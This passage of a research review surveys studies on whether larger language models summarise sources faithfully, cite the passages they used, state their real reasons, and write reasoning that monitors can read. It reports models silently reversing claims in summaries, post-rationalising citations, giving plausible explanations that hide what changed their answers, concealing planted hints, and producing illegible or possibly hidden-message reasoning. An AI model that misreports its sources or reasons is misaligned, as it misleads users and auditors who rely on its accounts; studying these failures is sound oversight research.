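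The power laws are a weak basis for predictions about current models. Each fit uses six or seven model sizes, and in Cerebras-GPT the boost from false statements barely changed above 2.7B parameters. Both families date from 2023 and consist of base models, which continue a text. They were not instructed to answer from the added sentence, and instruction tuning (further training on following requests) can change how much a model relies on its prompt.

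### Sources that contradict current models

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested newer models that had received this later training. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of a research report. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. For example, one might report that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs.

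The models had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate disclaimer. All 22 models summarised accepted claims faithfully more often than rejected ones, and the gap in percentage points was usually wider in larger models.

| Gap in faithful summaries (percentage points) | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, final version | 7.2 (8B) | 26.1 (70B) |
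| OLMo 3, after preference training | 11.3 (7B) | 24.7 (32B) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 23.2 (8B) | 31.4 (70B) |
| Tulu 3, before preference training | 6.3 (8B) | 4.2 (70B) |

The last row suggests that size alone did not widen the gap, because the larger Tulu 3 model had a slightly smaller gap than the 8B model before preference training. This training shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better-rated one more likely. Zahraei and colleagues propose that the pairs teach models to avoid repeating harmful or false claims, and that models then avoid repeating them even in summaries where that is the task. When they rebuilt the pairs to favour faithful summaries and repeated the training, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

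Preference training also made the failures harder to spot. On documents with harmful or prejudiced claims, the share of faithful summaries from the 70B Tulu 3 model fell from 91% to 36%, while the share that reversed the claim without signalling the change rose from 6% to 47%. An auditor who read only a reversed summary would think the document made the opposite claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest overall gap, at 32.3 points, but it reversed the claim without signalling the change for only 1% of these documents. It refused to summarise 47% of them, which an auditor can see.

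Silent reversals may be less common in ordinary use. When the researchers tried seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models were unfaithful 37 to 46% of the time, but nearly always by softening the claim. Only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed it. The posts were less forceful than the test documents, which presented their claims as the findings of large studies.

Instructing models to report the source faithfully helped most of them but made five of the 15 less faithful. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported the source's claim and added a disclaimer. The instruction forbade models from adding their own comments, and Gemma's faithfulness on documents about social groups fell by 26 points.

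### Whether reasoning improves grounding

On the paired documents, asking models to reason before summarising made the larger ones less faithful. The gap for the 70B Llama model grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. The share of rejected claims that Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised faithfully fell from 67% to 10%, largely because it began to treat the documents as parody or thought experiments. On the real posts, however, models that reasoned first were unfaithful less often, at rates of 17 to 42%. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to judge the source, but its effect on the summary depends on the source and the model.

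Models trained to reason show little change on ordinary material. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, covered more of a conversation than the similar DeepSeek-V3 (72% against 60%) but was less faithful to it. GPT-5 scored 96.4% for faithfulness, which was not a meaningful improvement on the older GPT-4o. The same pattern held for small models.

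These scores cover only the final text. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check each reasoning step from 10 models against the source, and found that steps can depart from it even when the answer is right. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that this problem is worse in small reasoning models, and worse in their reasoning than in their answers. So larger models may keep to a source better than smaller ones, unless it contradicts what they have memorised, in which case they may do worse.

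### Whether citations name the passage used

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104B model built for answering with citations. They gave it a question with five passages, then copied a few words from its answer into a passage it had not cited for those words, and asked again. The copied words added no real evidence, so a model that cited the passages it used should have kept its original citation. When the words went into a relevant passage that it had not cited at all, Command R+ cited that passage 57% of the time, compared with 12% for a passage chosen at random.

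*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control with no planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. The model switched its citation in this way for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% on a set drawn from other web pages, but never in the control.

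The two experiments used different prompts and different rules for choosing and counting the planted words, so the higher figure for Command R+ does not show that larger models cite less faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan also note that once the cartoon summary contains the planted words, a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it.

They then tested three search agents that other developers had made from the same 7B model by reinforcement learning. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The training had rewarded correct answers but did not penalize wrong citations. The agents normally run their own searches but could not in this test.

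Experiments on a model's internal activity fit the idea that citing is partly separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed the decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

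The strongest general models can also score poorly on the simpler test of whether their answers agree with the documents they cite. In a scientific question-answering task in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.42 on this measure, while a system with separate steps for checking evidence and correcting citations scored 0.76. GPT-5.5's answers were the most relevant to the questions, but when the retrieved text was noisy, the model relied mostly on its training.

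*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing models by size. The researchers gave 11 leading models questions in which the user suggested an answer, and asked each model to end by naming any information its answer depended on. They then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted the suggestion as having influenced a model if the model gave the suggested answer at first but no more than once in the four repeats.

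A model should credit the suggestion when it influenced the answer, and only then. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its family, credited 20% of the suggestions that had influenced it and 9% of those that had not. GPT-5 mini credited 71% and 65%, and the full GPT-5 credited 16% and 3%. Accuracy averaged across the two kinds of case was 0.56 for nano, 0.53 for mini and 0.56 for the full model, where guessing would score 0.50. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models, at 0.66, and the newer GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.56.

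The results for user suggestions may not apply to documents, since small open models made the opposite mistake when given the output of a search tool. Qwen3-8B credited the tool in 94% of cases where it had affected the answer and in 49% of cases where it had not. Training can correct much of this misreporting. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, with the final line rewritten to match the result of the removal test. Its score on user suggestions rose from 0.53 to 0.79, higher than that of any of the 11 leading models.

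## Whether larger models state their real reasons

A model that explains an answer in its own words, rather than citing a passage, can give any reason, and the explanation may sound convincing whether or not that reason affected the answer. Auditors who read these explanations need to know how often the stated reasons are the real ones, and whether that share rises or falls as models get larger.

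### Two kinds of faithfulness

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguished two properties that researchers had both called faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision, which in practice means naming the factors that changed the answer. Causal faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so that changing the text changes the answer. Only text written before the answer can be causally faithful, but an explanation written afterwards can still be true.

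Siegel and colleagues treat causal faithfulness as an addition to explanatory faithfulness. However, tests of causal faithfulness usually measure only whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. That dependence can exist when the model doesn't state its real reasons, and can be absent when it does.

Suppose the X-ray model can also write reports. In one case, the hospital's marker leads it to answer "pneumonia" immediately, and it then writes that it relied on the marker. The explanation is true, but the answer cannot have depended on it, because the model wrote it afterwards. In another case, the marker leads the model to write that the lower left lung looks cloudy, and the model bases its diagnosis on that sentence. If an auditor deletes the sentence, the diagnosis changes, so the answer does depend on the written reasoning. But the report never mentions the marker, which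 is the only reason the model wrote the sentence.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of causal faithfulness in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave models from the AI company Anthropic eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without written reasoning, and counted how often the answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it. In more detailed tests on one model, they also cut the reasoning short or planted mistakes in it. These tests ranked the eight tasks in much the same order as the first comparison did.

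How much the model's answers depended on its reasoning varied widely between tasks. In a model with 175 billion parameters, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 28% of the algebra problems and 96% of the easiest science questions.

A 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any smaller model on six of them. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models could not yet use written reasoning, because it barely improved their accuracy.

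Lanham and colleagues then tested models on addition problems, varying the difficulty by using 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. Larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and models of any given size were more likely to do so on easier sums. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model, especially for easy tasks.

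This conclusion applies only to causal faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the models reached their answers, and that reasoning a model writes after settling on an answer can still describe its reasons correctly.

#### The objection that the test measures knowledge

A model that can answer a question correctly without reasoning is unlikely to change its answer when it reasons. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and, when they reason, always take their final answer from that reasoning. Both get 95 right with reasoning. Without it, the larger model gets 90 of those 95 right and the smaller one gets 50. Reasoning therefore changes the larger model's answer on only 5 to 10 questions and the smaller model's on 45 to 50. The test would rate the larger model as much less faithful, although both follow their reasoning every time.

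Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, identified a related problem at the other end of the scale. A weak model may simply favour one letter, such as "A". It then gives the same answer with and without reasoning, just like a strong model that knows the answer. To separate the two cases, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and calculated

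normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same when reasoning is added) / (share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled).

For example, a weak model that nearly always picks "A" might give the same letter 90% of the time both when it reasons and when the options are shuffled, so it scores 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. A strong model might also keep 90% of its answers when it reasons. But with four options, the right answer keeps its letter after shuffling only about a quarter of the time, so the strong model scores 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. Without the correction, both models would get the same score.

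Bentham and colleagues applied both versions to three families of open models. With or without the correction, larger Llama 2 models depended less on their reasoning across the 7B, 13B and 70B sizes tested. In the smaller Pythia models, the correction removed much of the apparent unfaithfulness of the weakest ones. Across all the models and tasks, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score and 74% of the variation in the corrected one. They therefore doubted that the measure reveals much about faithfulness. Some of that correlation probably comes from the correction itself, since a model that can answer the questions correctly will pick different letters when the options change order.

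They also could not reproduce the effect of difficulty in addition problems. The 13B Llama 2 model depended most on its reasoning for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, although three model sizes are too few to locate a peak precisely.

#### When a model needs to write things down

In Xin's box-swapping experiment, by contrast, larger models followed their written steps more closely. Xin attributes the difference to whether a model needs the steps. Lanham and colleagues' largest model could answer most school science questions without written steps, but none of Xin's models could track four or more swaps without them.

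The type of planted error matters too. Xin discusses a 2026 experiment by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, in which errors planted in mathematical solutions reduced accuracy much less in larger models than in smaller ones. This looks like the reverse of Xin's finding because the errors differ in how easily a model can correct them. A model can often correct an arithmetic error by checking the numbers in the question. In the box task, it could recover only by redoing every earlier swap, and no model returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time. A larger model can therefore be better at noticing a local error and also more dependent on its notes.

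*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between easy and hard questions in newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer partway through its reasoning. They compared the probes with a second language model that read only the text written so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved at about the same rate.

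Boppana and colleagues summarised this as the average difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means the text keeps pace with the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's written reasoning lagged behind its internal state even on the hard science questions. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the probes had picked up something the model did not use.

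Boppana and colleagues also compared the full 671B DeepSeek-R1 with models of 1.5B to 32B parameters trained on its outputs. On the recall questions, the probes could generally predict the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models, although results for the 7B, 14B and 32B models were similar. They did not run this comparison on the science questions, which were too difficult for the smaller models. The evidence that large models write more unnecessary reasoning therefore comes from questions that are easy for large models.

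Even on these questions, some of the text reflected the model's actual reasoning. Models backtracked or wrote that they had realised something almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large shift in the predicted answer.

Training may matter more than size. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on their individual reasoning steps, and found that neither parameter count nor architecture predicted this dependence. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 depended on its steps more than the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was the best predictor in this sample, but Grok and Gemini models did not fit the pattern.

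### Whether the explanation names what changed the answer

To test whether a model's explanation is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that affected the answer, and the simplest way to know is to add it themselves. In the counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers insert a random word into a question and ask the model again. If the answer changes but the new explanation does not mention the word, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

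*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B. The model read that an older man was sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It gave a 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text did not settle the question. When the researchers added the word "greyish" before "building", it gave a 93.8% probability to the conclusion that the man was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which sounds reasonable but does not account for the change, since the man was sweeping the ground in both versions.

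A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole question in every explanation, since the explanation will then always mention the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues found something close to this in their 2024 experiments on Llama 2. On one set of common-sense questions, when an inserted word changed the answer, the explanation left it out only 24 to 32% of the time, the best result on any of the three datasets. But the explanations mentioned words that hadn't changed the answer almost as often. The correlation between how much a word changed the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it was 0.04 to 0.08.

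#### A score that depends on how often answers change

For their 2025 experiments, Siegel and colleagues used a simpler correlation that needs only the model's text. Each inserted word either changed the answer or did not, and each explanation either mentioned the word or did not. The correlation between these two facts is the phi-CCT (CCT stands for "correlational counterfactual test"):

phi-CCT = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)].

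TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of impactful words that the explanations mention. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless words they mention. The ratio of impactful to harmless words is k. A score of 0 means that a mention gives no information about whether the word mattered, and a score of 1 means that the explanations mention exactly the words that mattered.

Suppose that a model mentions 60% of impactful words and 20% of harmless ones. If the two kinds are equally common, k = 1 and the score is

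0.4 / √(0.8 × 1.2) ≈ 0.41.

If impactful words are a tenth as common as harmless ones, k = 0.1 and the score is

0.316 × 0.4 / √(0.26 × 0.84) ≈ 0.27.

The explanations are equally good in both cases, but the score falls by a third. When few words are impactful, most of the words the explanations mention are not, so a mention is weaker evidence that a word mattered.

The problem is serious in practice because inserting random words rarely changes an answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, so a model with the same rates of 60% and 20% would score about 0.12. This could distort comparisons between model sizes, since a larger model that is harder to confuse would score lower even if its explanations were equally informative. The score also favours short explanations, which mention fewer harmless words.

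Siegel and colleagues' alternative, F-AUROC, treats each explanation as a classifier that labels words as impactful or not. They prompt the model for explanations of five lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each length. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. Uninformative explanations score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

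The ratio of impactful to harmless words does not affect F-AUROC, because each rate is calculated within one of the two groups. A single point with rates of 60% and 20% gives an area of 0.7 whether impactful words make up half of all insertions or one in a hundred. Using several lengths also avoids penalizing a model merely for tending to write long explanations.

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. The other measures also improved with size and task accuracy, but F-AUROC had the strongest relationship with accuracy.

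This is the broadest evidence that scale makes explanations more truthful, but it comes from simple questions about everyday situations. A capable model's real reason for its answer to such questions is usually one that people would accept, so the same explanation can be both plausible and true. Siegel and colleagues caution that the result may not hold when a model has a reason to hide how it decided. Their test also checks only whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so it would miss one that described the word's effect in other terms.

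### Why newer tests disagree about size

Three studies from 2026 found a strong improvement with size, an improvement only among small models, and almost no relationship.

#### Asking a model to change its own answer

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found the strongest improvement. The researchers asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify a text and then make the smallest edit that would change their answer. For example, a model might turn a negative film review into a positive one by replacing "dull" with "engaging". The researchers then gave each model its edited text to classify, and counted the edit as faithful if the answer changed.

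The share of edits that worked rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But with the basic prompt, Llama models' success rate on film reviews rose from 3% at 1B parameters to 44% at 3B and 80% at 8B, then levelled off, reaching only 82% at 70B.

The larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as evidence. However, prompting could improve this measure without making the edits more faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to list the important words before editing, the edits usually matched human judgements better but did not change the model's answer more reliably.

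The test requires writing skill as well as self-knowledge. A 1B model may fail because it cannot write a clear negative review, even if it can tell which words it relied on. A large model can pass without identifying what mattered most in its own decision, because making the review plainly negative would change almost any competent classifier's answer.

#### Predicting a model from its explanations

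Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model would say about another patient who differs in one or two respects. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues calculated the gain as

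(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of its 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, mainly on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11 to 37%. The gain rose with each increase in size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of ability.

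They also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer:

| Highly misleading explanations | Smaller model | Larger or more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (GPT-5 nano) | 7.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have seen a reasonable rule that had nothing to do with sex.

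This case was atypical. On the income dataset, for example, explanations were more likely to mislead when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues attribute most failures to the difficulty of describing how the relevant facts combine, rather than to any attempt to hide bias.

To check whether any plausible explanation would have helped as much, they also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements provided most of the benefit, but the original explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The difference is small but consistent across the five families, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

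#### Planting a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint might be that a Stanford professor favoured option C, or that C was in a leaked answer key. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 40% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 90% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Young compared the models by these active parameters. Size measured this way explained only 7% of the variation (R² = 0.07). GPT-OSS 120B, with 5.1 billion active parameters, acknowledged hints 85% of the time. QwQ and OLMo-3.1-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ acknowledged hints 56% of the time and OLMo-3.1-Think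 81%.

The models came from nine families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. The OLMo models are the only closely related models in the sample with very different sizes, and their result depends on how the reasoning was judged. The score rose from 57% at 7B to 81% at 32B when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but fell from 80% to 72% when Young used a keyword search followed by a panel of three other models.

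#### What accounts for the different results

| | Test | Models | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The model edits a text to change its own answer | 10 models in 2 families, 1B to 72B | Strong improvement, mostly among smaller models |
| Mayne and colleagues | The explanation helps predict the model's answer to a similar case | 18 models in 5 families | Improvement in Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, no clear trend in proprietary models |
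| Young | The reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | 12 reasoning models in 9 families, 7B to 685B | Almost no relationship |

The results disagree partly because the tests covered different ranges of ability. A model needs some skill to write a useful explanation, and the smallest models in the first two tests lacked it. Young's smallest model had 7 billion parameters and training in long reasoning, so Young's results would not have shown the improvement that occurs when models first gain this skill.

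The tests also measure different kinds of honesty. Explaining how age and cholesterol affect a diagnosis means describing a complicated judgement clearly, which more capable models can be expected to do better. Admitting to following a hint is easy for any of these models, so the result depends more on whether training encouraged or discouraged it. Young's results by type of hint support this. The models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and a claim about their own earlier answer 36% of the time.

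Even among closely related models, such as the Qwen3 family, results can depend on the test. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the gain rose with model size. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that larger models were no better at disclosing hints before special training. Their models ranged from 4B to 235B, so their smallest model was also larger than the smallest in Mayne and colleagues' test.

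Hint tests have another weakness. Young counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer, so a model that claimed to follow every hint would get a perfect score. The same flaw lets a model pass the counterfactual test by repeating the question. Hase and Potts avoided it by also counting false admissions. Their score, √(TPR × (1 − FPR)), is 0 for a model that always admits to following the hint.

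Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less useful as models improve, because better models follow misleading hints less often. The remaining cases may be unusual, and a difference between a model that follows many hints and one that follows few may partly reflect the questions on which each model followed the hint. In Young's tests, hints changed 20 to 45% of answers, depending on the model.

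### How training changes faithfulness at a fixed size

To isolate the effect of training, Dhoot tested one model line, OLMo-3, at four stages of training, planting a wrong answer as a hint in the data attached to each question. After pretraining, the model followed the hint about one time in ten. It usually didn't mention the hint, but mostly because its output was repetitive or badly formatted.

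After fine-tuning on example responses, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often but also mentioned it more often when it did, omitting it in 43% of those cases. Preference training raised that share to more than half. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made the model less likely to follow the hint, but no more likely to mention it when it did.

After preference training, the model often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign without comment, so that its calculation led to the planted answer. A reader who checked the working might find the error but would not learn what caused it. The final answer may well have depended on the altered calculation. If so, the reasoning would be causally faithful but still conceal the real reason.

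What an auditor can learn also depends on whether they see a model's reasoning or only its final answers. Using a keyword search, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An auditor who sees only the final answers would miss most mentions of the hint, regardless of the model's size.

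Developers can also train models directly to disclose what influenced their answers. Hase and Potts ran models on the same question with and without a hint, and had another model use the reasoning to predict what the answer would have been without the hint. If the prediction failed, the original model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and training made such honest reasoning more likely. This raised GPT-OSS 120B's score for disclosing hints by about 35 points. When questions were changed in ordinary ways, without a hint, the explanations improved predictions by only about 2 points.

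Larger models gained more from this training, even though they were no more faithful before it. The training makes a model more likely to admit that it deferred to a supposed Stanford professor, but does not stop it from deferring. The benefit did not extend to hints against an answer rather than for one, so an auditor would need to test for those separately.

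## Whether the written reasoning can be read and checked

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check a model's written reasoning. It is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the text states the model's real reasons. A model could write its real reasons in a private shorthand, which would be of little use to an auditor who cannot follow it, or it could write a clear argument that had no effect on its answer.

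Researchers test the legibility of a model's written reasoning in three main ways. They ask a judge, usually another language model, to rate how readable it is. They ask people to find errors in it. They also give it to a weaker model and see whether that model can then reach the answer. These tests can disagree. If a solution reads smoothly but skips the hardest step, a judge may rate it highly while a weaker model still can't reach the answer.

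### Reasoning that turns into gibberish

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) used a judge model to test how legible the reasoning of 14 models was. DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of its responses scored above 7. Its reasoning often lapsed into random words and foreign characters before the model returned to coherent text in its final answer. The reasoning of Claude models was much more legible.

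Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning. Legibility also fell as questions got harder. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, so that models had to answer from the readable part, accuracy fell by 53%. These results suggest that larger models rely more on text that people cannot read.

A repeat of the R1 experiment casts doubt on this. R1 is an open-weight model, so many companies run it on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make it produce nonsense. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using a different company's server. The average illegibility score was 2.30, and no response scored above 5.

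R1's answers were also better on the second server, with 29% wrong compared with 40% in the original data. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the error rate was 48% instead of 78%. Both companies seem to have run R1 in the same compressed number format, so compression does not explain the difference. The most likely cause of R1's gibberish is a fault in the first server.

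Jose accepted that faulty servers had contaminated the results and that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims. The comparison between model sizes also needs to be checked for faulty servers, because a large model running on one would look like evidence that size harms legibility. Jose had also heard that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes the limits of using language models as judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

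Server faults at outside companies cannot explain every case of unreadable reasoning. nostalgebraist reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on such questions typically starts out odd but readable and soon becomes incomprehensible. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* also mentions gibberish in GPT-5's reasoning, but concludes that models still mostly reason in ways people can understand.

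#### Why a model might write odd text

Odd text in a model's written reasoning could be a useful shorthand. Developers often penalise long reasoning during training, which encourages a model to compress it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, list these penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning text to become less informative.

It could also be a leftover habit. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts little pressure on the model to drop useless phrases that happened to appear alongside correct answers. Or the model's language may drift, as words gradually take on meanings that only the model uses. Jose also raised the possibility of steganography, hiding a message inside other text.

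Deleting the odd text should lower a model's accuracy if the text is useful compression, but not if it is a leftover habit. If the language has drifted, deleting it might or might not lower accuracy. The 53% drop in accuracy that Jose found seems to favour compression, but the model also had to stop early, so it lost the chance to reason further in any language. In another test, Jose collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. Jose and nostalgebraist agree that illegible reasoning could help a model and still be worse than the legible reasoning it could have written.

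Training experiments show that reasoning text can be useful to a model without being a valid argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on grade-school maths problems paired with solutions to unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, but they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. In the main experiment, 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning, and the gap between correct answers and valid reasoning widened as problems became harder than those in training. An auditor who finds a mistake in the reasoning therefore cannot assume that the answer is wrong.

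### Whether people can find the errors

Readable text may not help a person check an answer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested this with 50 participants and six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. The researchers kept only the 27 that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the comparison. They then planted one error in some solutions.

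Each participant worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. On one problem they identified the important steps, on another they looked for errors, and on the last they rated how much they would trust the reasoning.

| Format | Participants who preferred it overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
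| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Participants most often preferred the format with a plan, but they located fewer errors in it than in the direct answer. Plain step-by-step reasoning was best for finding errors, and was also rated the easiest to understand. In the survey afterwards, participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, though they had raised the most false alarms with it.

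Each participant searched for errors in only one problem, so each percentage comes from a few dozen responses at most. The differences in false alarms amount to only a handful of responses, but those in locating errors are much larger. The researchers also planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the formats, so the formats were not all tested the same way. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) found no significant difference between formats in a smaller study, in which 18 graduate students saw reasoning from four models as a debate, a list of attempts or a combined diagram. They answered 79 to 82% of comprehension questions correctly, depending on the format.

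Lim and colleagues' participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These solutions averaged about four steps, while current reasoning models can write hundreds.

The wording of a model's reasoning may not reveal which steps affect its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having a model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of the original final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important. The first, that it might have made an error in the setup, had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be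 in the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Larger language models were better at picking out the consequential steps, but still fell far short of the best achievable score. Training a model specifically for the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

Du and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. The share of responses in which the model was more likely than not to succeed at every point, starting from the first step, rose from 25% at 1.7B parameters to 39% at 8B. No single step in these responses turned likely failure into likely success, although a step could still raise the odds considerably. The larger model may still have needed to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, since it did so each time it continued a response.

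### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

Developers increasingly use small, cheap models to monitor large ones, so it matters whether a weaker model can follow the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, introduced a measure called transfer utility. They calculate it as follows:

1. A strong model solves a problem and writes out its reasoning.
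2. A weaker model receives the problem and the first few steps of that reasoning, and tries to finish the solution.
3. The weaker model tries again with more and more of the reasoning, until it has seen all of it.
4. The researchers average the weaker model's accuracy over all these points.

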